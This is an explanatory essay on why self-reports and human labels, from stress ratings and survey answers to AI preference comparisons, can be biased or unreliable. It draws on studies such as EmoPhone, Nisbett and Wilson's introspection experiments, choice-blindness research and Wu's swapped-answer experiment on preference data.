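Answering may also change the feeling being reported. Someone who has to rate their stress ten times a day may notice it more, and then worry about it or take a break. Stone and colleagues point out that some health programmes have people record their own behaviour in order to change it. But they know of very few studies on how this effect develops over weeks of prompts, and without an objective measure, researchers can't tell whether the feeling changed or the way people report it did.

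Shrout and colleagues asked college students' roommates to report on the students' feelings. Like the students' own reports, the roommates' reports started high and then fell, which suggested that the students' experience of answering did not cause the pattern. Anvari and colleagues object that people partly judge others' feelings by their own, so the roommates may have become calmer as they got used to the survey.

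In the first wave of EmoPhone, every prompt included a question about whether answering had made the student feel more negative or more positive. In the second wave, the question was how students felt immediately after answering. These answers could show which prompts students found upsetting, but they are also self-reports. If regular prompts do lower stress, a model trained on students who received them may underestimate the stress of people who don't receive them.

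### Which minutes belong to the answer

To train a stress detector, a developer has to pair each answer with sensor data from a stretch of time, called a window. A student's answer has a time but no duration, so the developer has to choose how long the window is.

Suppose a student's heart rate is 70 beats per minute from 14:00, rises to 130 while she runs for a bus between 14:20 and 14:30, and returns to 70 when she sits down. At 14:50 she reads an upsetting message, and her heart rate rises to 90 and stays there until 15:00, when she is prompted and answers "very stressed". At 18:00, after an hour at a steady 80, she answers "not stressed at all". The table gives the average heart rate that the model would receive with each answer.

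| Window before the answer | "Very stressed" at 15:00 | "Not stressed at all" at 18:00 |
|---|---|---|
| 5 minutes | 90 | 80 |
| 30 minutes | 77 | 80 |
| 60 minutes | 83 | 80 |

With the 5-minute window, the model would learn from these two examples that stress goes with a faster heart rate. With the 30-minute window, it would learn the opposite, because the 20 calm minutes outweigh the 10 after the message. With the 60-minute window, it would again link stress with a faster heart rate, but only because of the run. Longer windows are also more likely to overlap. If two prompts arrive 40 minutes apart, their 60-minute windows share 20 minutes of data, even if the answers differ.

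No single window suits every feeling, because a fright may last a minute and worry about an exam may last all day. Zhang and colleagues computed features over the last 15 and the last 30 minutes, and added summaries of three-hour blocks from the same day and the day before. In the first two waves, they also asked students how many minutes their current emotional state had lasted. A developer could use those answers to choose a different window for each prompt, but this would add errors in the reported duration to errors in the reported emotion.

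Even with all these features, EmoPhone's models predict feelings only modestly well. When they predicted students' later answers from earlier data, the best AUROC was 0.673 for anger, 0.627 for stress and 0.548 for feeling depressed. When the researchers trained on some waves and tested on another, the best score for stress was 0.525, barely above chance. The sensors, the students and the number of prompts differed between waves, and the stress scale ran from −3 to +3 in the first two waves and from 0 to 6 in the third, so the drop can't be attributed to any one change.

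Laboratory studies that use the stressful task itself as the label avoid the problem of windows. *Stress Detection from Multimodal Wearable Sensor Data* reports 89% accuracy in separating stressful tasks from rest. WESAD, a widely used laboratory dataset, also contains self-reports, but its standard for stress is the task. Scores from such studies are not directly comparable with EmoPhone's, because the models predict what people were doing, not how they said they felt.

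*Translating Emotions to Annotations* (Singh, Budhiraja and colleagues, 2025) cites a study that compared three kinds of emotion label: the emotion a stimulus was meant to produce, the one an observer saw and the one the person reported. The self-reports were the hardest to predict. Singh and colleagues attribute this to uncertainty in how people perceive and interpret their emotions. Another possible reason is that everyone who watches the same video gets the same intended label, so a model can predict that label by recognising reactions to the video.

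### The prompts that people skip

A dataset contains only the prompts that people answered. EmoPhone's app sent 15 prompts a day in the first wave, 12 in the second and 10 in the third, but students answered about seven a day in all three, or roughly 45%, 58% and 70% of the prompts. The real shares must be lower, because these daily averages leave out days when a student answered nothing.

Skipping does little harm if it happens at random, but people may skip prompts because they are busy or upset. Suppose a student is stressed at 30 of 100 prompts and answers 40% of the prompts that arrive when she is stressed and 80% of the others. The dataset then contains 12 stressed answers and 56 calm ones, so she appears to be stressed 18% of the time instead of 30%.

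The developer can't detect this by testing the model on more of her answers, because the same kinds of moments are missing from the test data. A model that always predicts "calm" would be right for 82% of the answered prompts but only 70% of all 100. The bias can also go in the opposite direction if people ignore prompts while enjoying themselves with friends.

Developers often exclude people who answer too rarely, which can add to the bias. Zhang and colleagues dropped students who answered fewer than 30% of prompts or had too little sensor data, leaving 297 of 328. They warn that this probably removed students with less stable emotions. The remaining students may therefore be easier to predict than the people who would use a finished product.

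### A two-week questionnaire as the label for one day

Some developers who want to predict depression take their labels from a questionnaire instead of momentary ratings. A common choice is the PHQ-9, which asks how often nine symptoms, such as low mood and poor sleep, have bothered a person over the past two weeks. Each answer scores from 0 ("not at all") to 3 ("nearly every day"), so the total runs from 0 to 27.

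If a developer uses this total to label a single day of phone data, the label covers a period 14 times as long as the data. Someone who felt low on 8 of the 14 days would correctly answer "more than half the days". If the developer labels all 14 days as low, six of the labels will be wrong.

Adding up daily ratings would not necessarily reproduce a patient's score on the PHQ-9, a depression questionnaire. A review of phone-based depression research describes an app that asked patients about PHQ-9 symptoms every day. Patients reported more severe symptoms in the app than on the paper form. Imperfect recall could explain the difference, but so could embarrassment about reporting symptoms on paper.

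In the first two waves of EmoPhone, students filled in the PHQ-9 once, after about four weeks of data collection. The questions cover only the previous two weeks, so many of the days with data came before that period. The two waves contain about 4,700 days on which a student answered at least one prompt, but at most 191 PHQ-9 scores. If a developer labelled each day with the student's score and split the days at random into training and test sets, the model could identify a student from familiar places and habits and repeat the score from the training data. It would look accurate without having learned anything about depression. Combining each student's last two weeks of data into one example would match the period the questions cover, but would leave at most 191 examples.

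## How the audience, the topic and fatigue change the answer

A person can understand a question, remember the facts and still report something else. They may want to avoid embarrassment, finish sooner or influence what happens as a result.

### Embarrassing answers

After the 1976 presidential election, 78% of the people interviewed for the American National Election Studies, a long-running academic survey, said they had voted. Michael Traugott and John Katosh (1979) checked official records and could confirm a vote for only 61%. Incomplete records may explain some of the gap, but other comparisons have also consistently found more reported voters than confirmed ones.

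Tourangeau and Yan (2007), in *Sensitive questions in surveys*, reviewed research on subjects such as illegal drugs, abortion and sexual behaviour. They conclude that misreporting is common and that people edit their answers to avoid embarrassment in front of an interviewer or trouble with others who might find out. Fear of trouble can affect answers even when there is no interviewer. For example, an employee who rates their stress in an app provided by their employer may wonder whether a manager will see the rating.

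How much people misreport depends partly on whether they have anything embarrassing to report. Nonvoters, for example, have more reason than voters to misreport whether they voted. If the 1976 records were complete and every voter answered truthfully, then out of every 100 people, 61 voted and said so, 17 falsely said they had voted, and 22 admitted they had not. In that case, 17 of the 39 nonvoters, or 44%, misreported.

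A classifier trained on these answers would therefore get 78 "voted" labels, 17 of them wrong, and 22 "did not vote" labels, all correct. If it reproduced the answers perfectly, it would score 100% against the survey but find only 22 of the 39 nonvoters, or 56%. More answers of the same kind would not help, because the error is systematic.

Some groups also misreport more than others. Slides published by the National Academies cite a 2014 study by Peter Preisendörfer and Felix Wolter, which found that women, older people and more educated people were more likely to under-report criminal offences. Suppose 20% of both more and less educated people have a conviction, but 80% of the less educated offenders admit it and only 50% of the more educated ones do. The labels would then show convictions for 16% of the less educated group and 10% of the more educated group, and a model trained on them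 would learn a difference that does not exist.

People with something to hide may also be missing from the data. Nonvoters are less likely than voters to take part in surveys, according to *Sensitive Topics and Reluctant Respondents*, and those who do take part often misreport whether they voted. Both problems make voters look more common than they are.

### With and without an interviewer

People admit more when they don't have to tell another person. In *Social Desirability Bias in CATI, IVR, and Web Surveys*, Kreuter, Presser and Tourangeau (2008) asked recent university graduates about flattering and unflattering parts of their academic history. They randomly assigned each graduate to a telephone interviewer, an automated telephone system or a web form, then checked the answers against university records. Graduates who used the web form reported more sensitive information, and reported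 it more accurately, than those who spoke to an interviewer, with the automated system in between.

The records let the researchers separate two effects that most such comparisons mix. A web survey might find more failed courses because people answer it more honestly, or because more people who failed courses take part. Which questions the graduates considered sensitive also depended on their own records, presumably because a question about failed courses is harmless to someone who never failed one.

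Answers to questions about feelings also differ widely between telephone and web surveys, though nobody can check those answers. ICMA, an association of local government managers, reports that the Pew Research Center found satisfaction with family life 18 percentage points higher by telephone than on the web. People may not want to tell a stranger that they are unhappy at home. Some of the gap could also come from the order of the options, which affects people differently when they hear the options than when they read them.

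If a developer combined telephone and web answers like these, and the people who answered by telephone were mostly older, a model could learn that older people are happier with their families when the difference came only from how they answered. Subtracting a fixed amount from every telephone answer would not solve this, because the effect of the interview method varies by topic. In an American survey on sexual behaviour, people who completed the questions themselves reported more partners, more sexually transmitted diseases and more condom use than people who answered an interviewer, but both groups reported about the same lifetime drug use.

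### When a "yes" leads to more questions

People also misreport facts that don't embarrass them. Many questionnaires contain filter questions, which determine whether a person gets further questions on a subject. For example, someone who says they bought a coat last month may then have to give the price, the shop and the date. After a few rounds, respondents can learn that answering "no" is quicker. Eckman and colleagues call the resulting false "no" answers motivated misreporting.

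To test whether people say "no" to avoid follow-up questions, researchers change when the follow-ups appear. In the grouped version, people answer all the filter questions before they see any follow-ups, so they can't yet know that a "yes" leads to more questions. In the interleaved version, the follow-ups come immediately after each "yes". Early experiments with mental health questions produced fewer yeses in the interleaved version, but people might have wanted to avoid the subject rather than the extra questions. Frauke Kreuter, Susan McCulloch and colleagues (2011) therefore used mainly harmless topics and found the same effect.

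The grouped version could still be the less accurate one, because people who tend to agree with anything might say yes too often. To check, Stephanie Eckman, Kreuter and colleagues (2014) linked answers from a telephone survey to administrative records. They found strong support for the explanation that people given the interleaved version were hiding true yeses, and less support for the explanation that people given the grouped version were giving false ones. The effect did not appear every time, so a developer can't assume that every filter question causes it.

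People who use a health app that asks about headaches every day might start answering "no" to avoid follow-up questions. Suppose a user has a headache on 15 of her first 50 days and 15 of the next 50, and each "yes" brings eight more questions. If she reports all 15 at first but only 9 later, her headaches appear to have fallen by 40%. A model trained on her answers might link this apparent improvement to whatever else changed over those months, such as the weather or a new medicine.

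Labelling tools often require more work for some labels than for others. A worker who says a photograph contains bicycles may have to draw a box around each one, while a worker who says it contains none can move on. If workers behave like survey respondents, they will miss bicycles more often than they report ones that aren't there, especially late in a session. For the same reason, preference data may contain too many ties if raters have to explain why they prefer one AI answer but not why they called two answers equal.

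The evidence from labelling so far is indirect. Workers avoiding extra questions may explain part of the gap in the 2022 experiment on tweets, but the versions it compared also differed in other ways. Beck came closer to a direct test, finding that workers corrected fewer of a computer's wrong suggestions when a correction took more work. Similarly, Eckman and colleagues report that when researchers remind survey respondents of their answer from a previous round, they tend to say it still applies instead of updating it. An app that fills in yesterday's symptoms for its users may therefore record illnesses as lasting longer than they did.

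### Tiredness over a long session

People may also put less thought into their answers as a session goes on, even when no answer is quicker than another. Mirta Galesic and Michael Bosnjak (2009) tested this by varying the order of question blocks in a web survey. When questions came later, people answered them faster, wrote less in text boxes and gave more similar ratings to items in a grid. The content of the questions can't explain the difference, because the same questions appeared at different points for different people.

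In the extreme case, called straightlining, a person gives the same response to every item. This can make answers to unrelated questions correlate. Suppose half of all people sleep badly, half have back pain, and the two are unrelated. If 20% of people repeat their answer about sleep for the question about back pain, the answers will have a correlation of 0.2. A model trained on them would learn to predict back pain partly from bad sleep, and this would also work on test data from the same questionnaire.

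Fatigue is harder to establish in labelling tasks because labellers may also become more accurate and conscientious with experience, as work cited by Eckman and colleagues suggests. The small decline in hateful and offensive labels over a session is therefore not clear evidence of fatigue. In the delivery game described earlier, people who had learned to judge paths by regret failed to apply the rule to a new game, and Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues suspect that the training had tired them.

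Developers often lack the data to check afterwards whether effects such as fatigue influenced the labels. According to Eckman's teaching slides, *Collecting High Quality Training Data*, most labelling tools do not record how long each answer took, who gave it or the order in which the items appeared.

### People who know they are training an AI

People may also change their answers to influence the system that learns from them. *Humans Forgo Reward to Instill Fairness into AI* (Treiman, Ho and Kool, 2023) tested this with the ultimatum game. One player proposes how to split a sum of money, and if the other rejects the offer, neither gets anything. Someone who cared only about money would accept any offer above zero, but people often reject offers they consider unfair.

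The researchers recruited 217 people online and analysed the decisions of 213. Each person responded to 24 offers of $1 to $6 out of $10, half from an AI and half from another person. The researchers told 110 participants that their choices would train an AI they would face in a later session, and reminded them in every round with a picture of a webcam. The other 103 were told nothing about training.

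Participants who thought they were training an AI rejected more of the offers that the researchers defined as unfair ($3 or less). The gap, estimated from the test statistics, was about 0.36 standard deviations, which is conventionally between a small and a medium effect. The groups did not differ significantly in how often they accepted offers of $4 or more.

These participants might have been acting out of self-interest, since a fairer AI would make them better offers later. A second experiment with 339 people therefore added a group who believed that only other people would face the AI they trained. This group accepted fewer unfair offers than the control group, by about 0.69 standard deviations. People training an AI they would face themselves also accepted fewer than the control group, by about 0.62. The difference between the two training groups was not statistically significant.

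Insisting on fairness cost these people very little. They received 5% of their winnings from one randomly chosen round, so rejecting a $3 offer cost them 15 cents if that round was chosen and nothing otherwise. Treiman and colleagues acknowledge that people might behave differently with more money at stake.

The change also lasted beyond the training session. *The consequences of AI training on human decision-making* (Treiman, Ho and Kool, 2024) reports five experiments, each with roughly 200 to 300 people. Some participants returned two or three days later and learned that their choices would no longer train an AI, but those who had trained one before continued to reject more unfair offers. According to Government Technology's *As We Train AI, Researchers Find It May Be Training Us*, the effect also held when the researchers removed the webcam picture, which makes it less likely that people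 were only reacting to feeling watched.

The participants' motive remains uncertain. In *Humans change their own behavior when training AI*, a WashU news article, Kool says that they may not have been thinking about the future, and that the experiment may have brought out their tendency to reject unfair offers. A later paper, *Do People Think Fast or Slow When Training AI?* (Treiman, Ho and Kool, 2025), supports this explanation. Some of its participants trained an AI that would respond to offers instead of making them. They rejected unfair offers even though accepting them would have earned money immediately and taught the AI to accept low offers from them later.

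Mentioning AI training may not be enough to change behaviour. In *Opting In?*, Treiman, Ho and Kool (2026) let people choose whether to agree to AI training and whether to read how it would use their data. Most agreed, and most did not read the information. Those who agreed without reading behaved much like people who knew nothing about the training, while those who read it rejected more unfair offers. Because people chose whether to read, those who did may already have differed from the others.

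### What this means for preference data

People who are paid to compare AI answers usually know that their choices will train a model. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues cite the Treiman experiments as a reason to treat such choices as survey answers rather than direct observations of stable preferences. But the experiments recorded decisions about money in a game, so they don't show how much this knowledge affects comparisons of AI answers.

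Suppose a rater enjoys flattering replies but thinks that an AI should not flatter people. As a user, she would choose the flattering reply, but as a trainer, she might choose the blunt one. Neither choice is a mistake. A developer needs her choice as a user to predict what users will enjoy, and her choice as a trainer to learn how people think an AI should behave. If she is asked "Which answer is better?", she has to decide which choice to report.

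Treiman describes a similar problem with self-driving cars. People who know their driving will train a car might drive more carefully than usual, but a car that never runs a yellow light could be dangerous in a city where other drivers expect it to. Developers who want the AI to follow people's ideals might prefer the careful driving, but they would still need to know that it differs from how people normally drive.

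Some people may try to make the AI fairer, but others may share less of what they know. Cullen, Li and Li (2025), in *Labor as Capital*, found in an online experiment that American workers held back some of their expertise when they learned that an AI could be trained to replicate it, because they were worried about their careers. A professional who rates AI answers in their own field might have the same worry and explain less about what makes an answer good.

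Companies often cannot hide that people's choices will be used to train AI, because privacy rules increasingly require them to disclose this and ask for consent. If only some people read the notice, the dataset will mix choices from some people who were thinking about the AI and some who were not. A reward model trained on both would treat them as the same kind of preference.

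## What people's explanations of their own choices are worth

Developers sometimes ask people to explain their choices. A rater who prefers one of two AI answers may say she chose it because it is clearer. Her explanation is a claim about what caused her preference, and it can be wrong even if she reports the preference itself correctly. For example, she may have chosen the answer because it was longer.

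In *Telling More Than We Can Know*, Nisbett and Wilson (1977) argued that people have little or no direct access to the mental processes behind their judgements. They accepted that people know their own feelings, evaluations and plans better than an observer does. Their argument is therefore more a reason to doubt the rater's explanation of her choice than the choice itself, and it gives little reason to doubt a student's stress rating.

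They did find some problems with people's reports of their own states. In one experiment they reviewed, people agreed to repeat a task with painful electric shocks. Those given a poor reason for continuing then learned faster and had weaker skin responses than those given a good reason, as if the shocks hurt less, but they did not report significantly less pain.

### Stockings, detergents and a job applicant

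In their best-known experiment, Nisbett and Wilson showed 52 passers-by a row of four identical pairs of nylon stockings and asked which was the best quality. People chose the pair on the far right almost four times as often as the pair on the far left. Nobody mentioned position when the interviewers asked why, and almost everyone denied that it had mattered when asked directly.

In another experiment, 81 students memorised pairs of words, including "ocean" and "moon", and later had to name things such as a detergent, for which the related answer was "Tide". Across eight such pairs, memorising the words doubled the share of students who gave the related answer, from 10% to 20%. Asked for their reasons, students said things like "My mother uses Tide" and almost never mentioned the word pairs, although nearly all could still remember them.

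Nisbett and Wilson proposed that when people are asked why they did or felt something, they answer by looking for a plausible cause. Someone who says they enjoyed a party because they liked the people there may be relying on a common theory about why people enjoy parties. If so, an outsider who knows the theory should give the same explanation without having been at the party.

Nisbett and a colleague tested this with a job application. They varied five facts about the applicant, such as whether she was attractive, had excellent grades or had spilled coffee on the interviewer's desk. Participants read the file, judged the applicant and estimated how much each fact had influenced them. Observers who never saw the file guessed how such facts would influence a person. The table shows how closely participants' estimates matched the facts' true effects and the observers' guesses.

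| Judgement | Correlation with true effects | Correlation with observers' guesses |
|---|---|---|
| Intelligence | 0.94 | 0.99 |
| Sympathy towards clients | 0.14 | 0.84 |
| Flexibility | 0.11 | 0.77 |
| Liking | −0.31 | 0.89 |

Participants and observers were both accurate about the intelligence judgement, where everyone knows that grades are supposed to count. Both groups were wrong in similar ways about the other judgements.

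On this account, people explain their choices most accurately when the cause is obvious and plausible, or when they have learned explicit rules for the judgement. Nisbett and Wilson give the example of university admissions officers, who can say fairly well how they weigh an application. Raters with detailed written guidelines may be able to explain their judgements similarly well. A rater asked only "Which answer is better?" is closer to the people choosing stockings, and is unlikely to write that she preferred an answer because it was on the right.

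### Objections to the experiments

Eliot Smith and Frederick Miller replied in 1978 that Nisbett and Wilson had never defined the processes that people supposedly cannot report, and had stated their claim in a way that no evidence could refute. They also objected to the statistics, and when they reanalysed the job application experiment, they found clear evidence that participants had some access to their own reasons.

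The correlations in the table are weak evidence because each compares averages for only five facts. If the five facts are treated as a random sample, the formula for sampling error given earlier, 1/√(N − 3), gives about 0.71, so a measured correlation of 0.14 is compatible with a true value anywhere from about −0.85 to 0.91. Averages also hide differences between individuals. One participant may have known that the coffee put her off, even if it made no difference to the group as a whole.

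The stocking experiment has the same limitation. Suppose 20 of the 52 people chose the pair on the right, when an even split would give 13. Position would then have swayed about seven of them, but nobody can tell which seven, so no individual explanation can be shown to be false. Nisbett and Wilson conceded that people might have denied the effect of position to avoid looking foolish. *Subjects' access to cognitive processes* (1981) similarly argued that Nisbett and Wilson's data could reflect what participants thought the researchers expected.

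The philosophical paper *Telling Just What We Know* (2025) argues that researchers have confused a decision process with its causes. A shopper may have compared the stockings, found the last pair smoother and chosen it for that reason. If its position made it seem smoother, her report of the comparison is still accurate, even though she doesn't know why the pair seemed smoother.

K. Anders Ericsson and Herbert Simon argued in 1980 that the accuracy of a report depends on what researchers ask for and when. People can usually report thoughts they are attending to, especially if they speak while doing the task. But they have to guess if a researcher asks about an influence they never noticed, or asks for a general explanation long afterwards. By this standard, a rater who says "that date is wrong" while reading is a better source than one who explains her choice at the end of the session.

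Newer evidence also suggests that people have partial access to how they make choices. *Introspective access to value based multi attribute choice processes* cites research in which people's confidence in a choice often tracked how good the choice was.

### Swapped faces

A researcher who wants to show that a person's explanation is false needs to know something about the choice that the person has missed. Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2005) did this with a card trick in *Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome*. They showed 120 people 15 pairs of photographs of women's faces and asked which face in each pair was more attractive. After some choices, the experimenter handed over the chosen photograph and asked for the reasons, but for three of the 15 pairs he secretly handed over the other photograph.

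People noticed only 46 of 354 swaps (13%) at the time. Including everyone who later claimed to have noticed something raises the figure to at most 26%. Swaps between dissimilar faces were no easier to spot than swaps between similar ones. The researchers called this failure to notice the swaps "choice blindness".

Most people who missed a swap explained a choice they had not made. Some mentioned features that only the swapped-in face had. One man who had picked a blonde woman, for example, said he preferred dark hair. Independent raters found these explanations as confident, detailed and emotional as the ones people gave for their real choices. But a few explanations could only have been about the original face, as when one person praised a smile while holding a photograph of a solemn woman.

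Johansson and colleagues suggest, as a radical reading, that people may invent explanations of their ordinary choices just as often. Their data don't establish this, because a true explanation and an invented one can sound alike, and in an ordinary choice the person is at least holding a photograph of the face they preferred.

Some people may notice a swap and keep quiet. In *Social cues for experimenter incompetence influence choice blindness* (Marchant, Navarrete and colleagues, 2025), people were more likely to report the mismatch when the experimenter seemed unreliable. Politeness or trust can't be the whole explanation, though, because Vogel found in a thesis that people still missed false feedback after being told to look for it.

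### Reversed opinions

In *Lifting the Veil of Morality*, Hall, Johansson and Strandberg (2012) asked 160 people in a park to rate their agreement with 12 moral statements from 1 to 9. A hidden paper slip then reversed the meaning of two of the statements. Someone who had agreed that the government should be forbidden to monitor e-mail on a large scale now appeared to have agreed that it should be permitted. The experimenter then asked people to read out some of their answers and explain them.

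Participants corrected about half of the reversed answers, but 69% missed at least one. Raters who did not know the original answers judged that 53% of participants had argued clearly for the opposite of their own view at least once. Participants corrected extreme answers more often, but they still missed 31% of the reversals of answers at the very ends of the scale.

The same group then tried to change how people intended to vote (Hall, Strandberg and colleagues, 2013, *How the Polls Can Be Both Spot On and Dead Wrong*). Shortly before the 2010 Swedish election, they secretly altered the answers of 113 voters so that each voter's total favoured the opposing coalition. The voters corrected 22% of the altered answers they had to explain. Their voting intentions then moved an average of 15.9 points towards the opposing side on a 100-point scale, compared with 1.7 points in a control group whose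 answers were left unaltered.

The researchers report that 48% of these voters were willing to consider changing coalition, but that figure includes 12% who were undecided both before and after. About 29% left the side they had supported, and most of those became undecided instead of switching to the other.

The shift did not recur in Argentina. Rieznik, Moscovich and colleagues (2017), in *A massive experiment on choice blindness in political decisions*, ran a similar experiment on the streets of Buenos Aires before the 2015 presidential election. The 56 participants detected 40% of the altered answers they discussed, but none of those who supported a candidate changed their vote. In an online version with about 3,100 people, participants missed 55% of the alterations, and voting intentions changed about as often in the control group (3.9%) as in the group whose answers were altered (5%).

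People in the online experiment were less confident in altered answers than in unaltered ones, even when they did not ask to correct them. Rieznik and colleagues take this as a sign that people unconsciously detected the changes. The lower confidence may also have a simpler cause. The software always moved altered answers close to the middle of the scale, and people may feel less sure of moderate answers.

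The share of swaps people miss depends heavily on the procedure. In *Depolarizing American voters*, people corrected 12% of altered political answers in an experiment on paper and 41% in one on a computer. The study suggests that people accept the answers on paper as evidence of what they think because it is so improbable that a sheet would rewrite itself, whereas most people have seen a computer malfunction. An app that shows users their earlier answers could influence them similarly if it shows the wrong ones.

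### Helping people remember a choice

In *How Something Can Be Said About Telling More Than We Can Know* (2006), Johansson, Hall and colleagues presented choice blindness as a way to continue Nisbett and Wilson's research. In *A gap in Nisbett and Wilson's findings?* (2013), Petitmengin, Remillieux and colleagues used the same method to argue that people can learn more about their choices than Nisbett and Wilson thought.

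They repeated the face experiment with 30 students. After two of the three swaps, the experimenter asked for reasons in the usual way. After the other, she left the photograph face down and interviewed the student for 17 to 45 minutes. She asked the student to think back to the moment of choosing, and followed up with questions such as "What do you look at first?" and "And then?". She never asked why the student had chosen that face. The student turned the photograph over only after the interview.

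Students detected 80% of the swaps after a guided interview and 33% without one, including swaps they identified only at the end. The difference was also large for swaps they noticed immediately (8 of 25 after an interview, 5 of 48 without one).

The interviewer knew which photographs had been swapped and could have given hints, although the researchers checked the transcripts for suggestions about the faces. A more basic problem is that people can detect a swap just by remembering the face. Someone who has spent half an hour recalling a woman's eyes and mouth will probably notice if the photograph shows a different woman. The study therefore shows that people can recover details of a choice that they would otherwise lose, but not that they can identify what caused the choice.

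Half an hour per label is too long for most datasets. Developers could still use the same style of questioning by asking "What did you notice first?" instead of "Why did you choose this one?", because the second question invites people to theorize rather than remember.

### How giving reasons changes the choice

Asking people for their reasons can also change their judgement. Wilson and Schooler (1991), in *Thinking too much*, had 49 students rate brands of strawberry jam and compared the ratings with those of experts. Students who first analysed why they felt as they did agreed less with the experts than students who just rated the jams. In a second experiment, 243 students chose college courses. Those who analysed their reasons and those who evaluated every attribute of every course made choices that matched expert opinion less well.

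This probably happens because some reasons are easier to put into words than others. A student may like a jam for a flavour she can't describe, but find it easy to write that it is lumpy. After writing that, she may rate the jam lower.

Experts are not necessarily the right standard for taste, and Wilson, Lisle and colleagues (1993) acknowledge that an opinion someone has thought about may be better informed. They therefore looked at how satisfied people were later with their own choices. Students who had analysed their reasons before choosing a poster to take home were less happy with it a few weeks later than students who had not.

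Developers who want to predict which AI answers people will enjoy may get worse labels if they ask raters for their reasons before the choice. Asking afterwards keeps the explanation from affecting that choice, but raters who know they will have to justify every decision may start choosing the answers that are easiest to defend.

### Swapped AI answers

Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, applied the card trick to preference data. Fifty people recruited online each compared 20 pairs of AI replies from HH-RLHF, a public preference dataset from the AI company Anthropic. They saw each conversation with its two replies side by side and picked the better one. After half of the choices, a new page showed a single reply under the words "You selected this response as the better one", and people were asked to justify the choice. In four of these cases, the page showed the reply the person had rejected.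 The reply had no A or B label, and people could not look back at the pair.

In 182 of the 200 swaps (91%), the written justification did not mention that the answer was the wrong one. Wu used language models to sort the justifications by content, then checked the results by hand:

| Content of the justification | Number | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Reports the swap | 18 | "This is not the answer I selected" |
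| Fits only the answer originally chosen | 69 | Praises further details about Columbus that the displayed answer lacks |
| Fits only the answer displayed | 42 | "It provides a clear list of steps" |
| Too vague to tell | 71 | "Good response. I like it" |

One participant chose an answer that linked the name Lucifer to the planet Venus. The page then showed the other answer, which wrongly called Lucifer a planet and the brightest object in the sky after the sun and moon. The participant praised it for being "specific and accurate".

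In most of the 111 unreported swaps with a justification specific enough to trace (69, or 62%), the justification fitted the answer the person had really chosen. These people may have written from memory without rereading the page. Some matches could also be accidental, since two answers to the same question often have a lot in common. Wu did not classify the justifications from ordinary trials for comparison.

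The 91% figure is also based on what participants wrote, which may differ from what they noticed. Participants were counted as not having detected a swap if they realised the answer was wrong but filled in the box to get on with the task, or if they merely criticised the displayed answer. When the questionnaire at the end is included, 40% of participants showed some awareness of the swaps, including nine who had not objected to any at the time.

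### What the swaps imply about recorded choices

Wu concludes that the way developers collect preference data shapes the data, and that people can't detect when this has happened. The experiment supports only part of this. Each participant made a real choice before the swap, and the software recorded it, so nothing on the next page could make that choice wrong. Ordinary labelling systems don't swap answers, so the 91% doesn't estimate how many of their labels are wrong.

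A person can also have a stable preference and still miss a swap. Suppose a rater reliably prefers short answers but forgets the wording of each one as soon as she has clicked. She would make the same choice again tomorrow, but if the next page showed the answer she rejected as her choice, she might accept it and find something to praise in it. To test whether her choices are stable, a researcher would have to show her the same pair again, which Wu leaves for future work. Wu's other experiments, on reward models trained with deliberately reversed labels and on language models as judges, don't test this either.

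Missed swaps are still some evidence that people hold their preferences weakly, since people corrected swapped answers more often when their moral opinions were extreme than when they were mild. Wu also cites research in which people who were misled into thinking they had chosen a particular face preferred that face in later choices. If a software fault made a labelling tool display the wrong answer as the rater's choice, the rater could carry the false preference into the next comparison.

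The result applies more directly to written reasons. "It provides a clear list of steps" accurately described the answer on the page, but it can't have been the reason for choosing a different answer. Developers can therefore often trust a justification as a judgement about the text (an object label) while doubting it as an account of what caused the choice (a self-report).

### Training on reasons and checking labels with them

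Much of the machine-learning research on annotators' reasons, usually called rationales, only requires them to describe the item accurately. In 2007, Omar Zaidan, Jason Eisner and Christine Piatko used film reviews in which annotators had highlighted the passages that showed whether the reviewer liked the film. They made copies without those passages and trained a classifier to be less certain about the copies. It was more accurate than one trained on the labels alone. The highlighted words helped because they were evidence of the reviewer's opinion, whether or not they had convinced the annotator.

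Training a model on written explanations doesn't always make it more accurate. In 2018, Oana-Maria Camburu and colleagues collected explanations for a dataset of about 570,000 sentence pairs, labelled by whether the first sentence implies the second, contradicts it or does neither. A model trained to predict the label and write an explanation was about as accurate as one trained only to predict the label.

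Asking for a rationale can also improve the labels. In 2016, Tyler McDonnell, Matthew Lease and colleagues asked online workers whether web pages were relevant to a search, and had some of them copy out a passage that supported their answer. These workers judged more accurately and took little extra time. Asking for reasons had the opposite effect with the strawberry jam, probably because people can point to a relevant passage on a page but find it hard to put a jam's appeal into words.

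Developers can check only some of the reasons raters give for their preferences. They can verify a claim that an answer gets a fact wrong, but not a claim that it "flows better", and a rater who writes that may really be responding to the answer's length. A model trained on many reasons of this second kind would learn how people justify their preferences, which may differ from what they respond to. Some preference datasets, including HelpSteer2-Preference, store a written justification with each choice, so developers can at least separate the reasons they can check from those they can't.

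Developers might also find wrongly recorded labels by looking for justifications that don't fit the recorded answer. Wu's data provide a rough estimate of how well this would work if a faulty labelling tool saved and displayed the wrong answer. Of the 200 justifications, 18 reported the error and 69 fitted only the answer originally chosen, so a careful reader could have caught 87 errors (43.5%). The other 113 were too vague or fitted the wrong answer. A justification that contradicts its label is therefore a good reason to check the label, but one that agrees with it is much weaker evidence that the label is right.

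## What happens when the same person is asked twice

Wu's experiment showed that people often overlook a swapped answer, but it did not test whether they would make the same choice again. A test-retest study checks this by asking the same people the same question again after an interval. If someone gives two different answers about something that has not changed, at least one of them must be wrong. Matching answers can also be wrong, since people can repeat a mistake.

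### Why two answers differ

When a student rates her stress as 2 on Monday and 5 on Thursday, her stress may have changed, or the difference may be random error. She might also have no clear sense of how stressed she is and pick a number more or less at random each time.

If an app asks someone to rate a feeling again after five minutes, they will probably remember their first rating and repeat it, whether or not it was accurate. A short interval therefore makes answers look more reliable than they are, while a long one leaves time for the feeling itself to change. For a feeling that changes by the hour, there may be no interval that avoids both problems.

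### People who may have no opinion

Converse's *The Nature of Belief Systems in Mass Publics* (1964) makes the classic argument that many people have no opinion to report. It uses a study that interviewed the same Americans in 1956, 1958 and 1960. On some issues, only 13 people in 20 took the same side in successive interviews, according to Caracas Chronicles' *Philip Converse* (2007). If everyone had answered by tossing a coin, about 10 in 20 would have done so.

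Answers given two years apart were almost as weakly correlated as answers given four years apart. If people had simply changed their minds, the correlation should have kept falling. For example, if real change reduced it to 0.6 over two years, another two years of similar change should reduce it to about 0.36. Converse concluded that many of the answers were non-attitudes, which people chose almost at random to oblige the interviewer.

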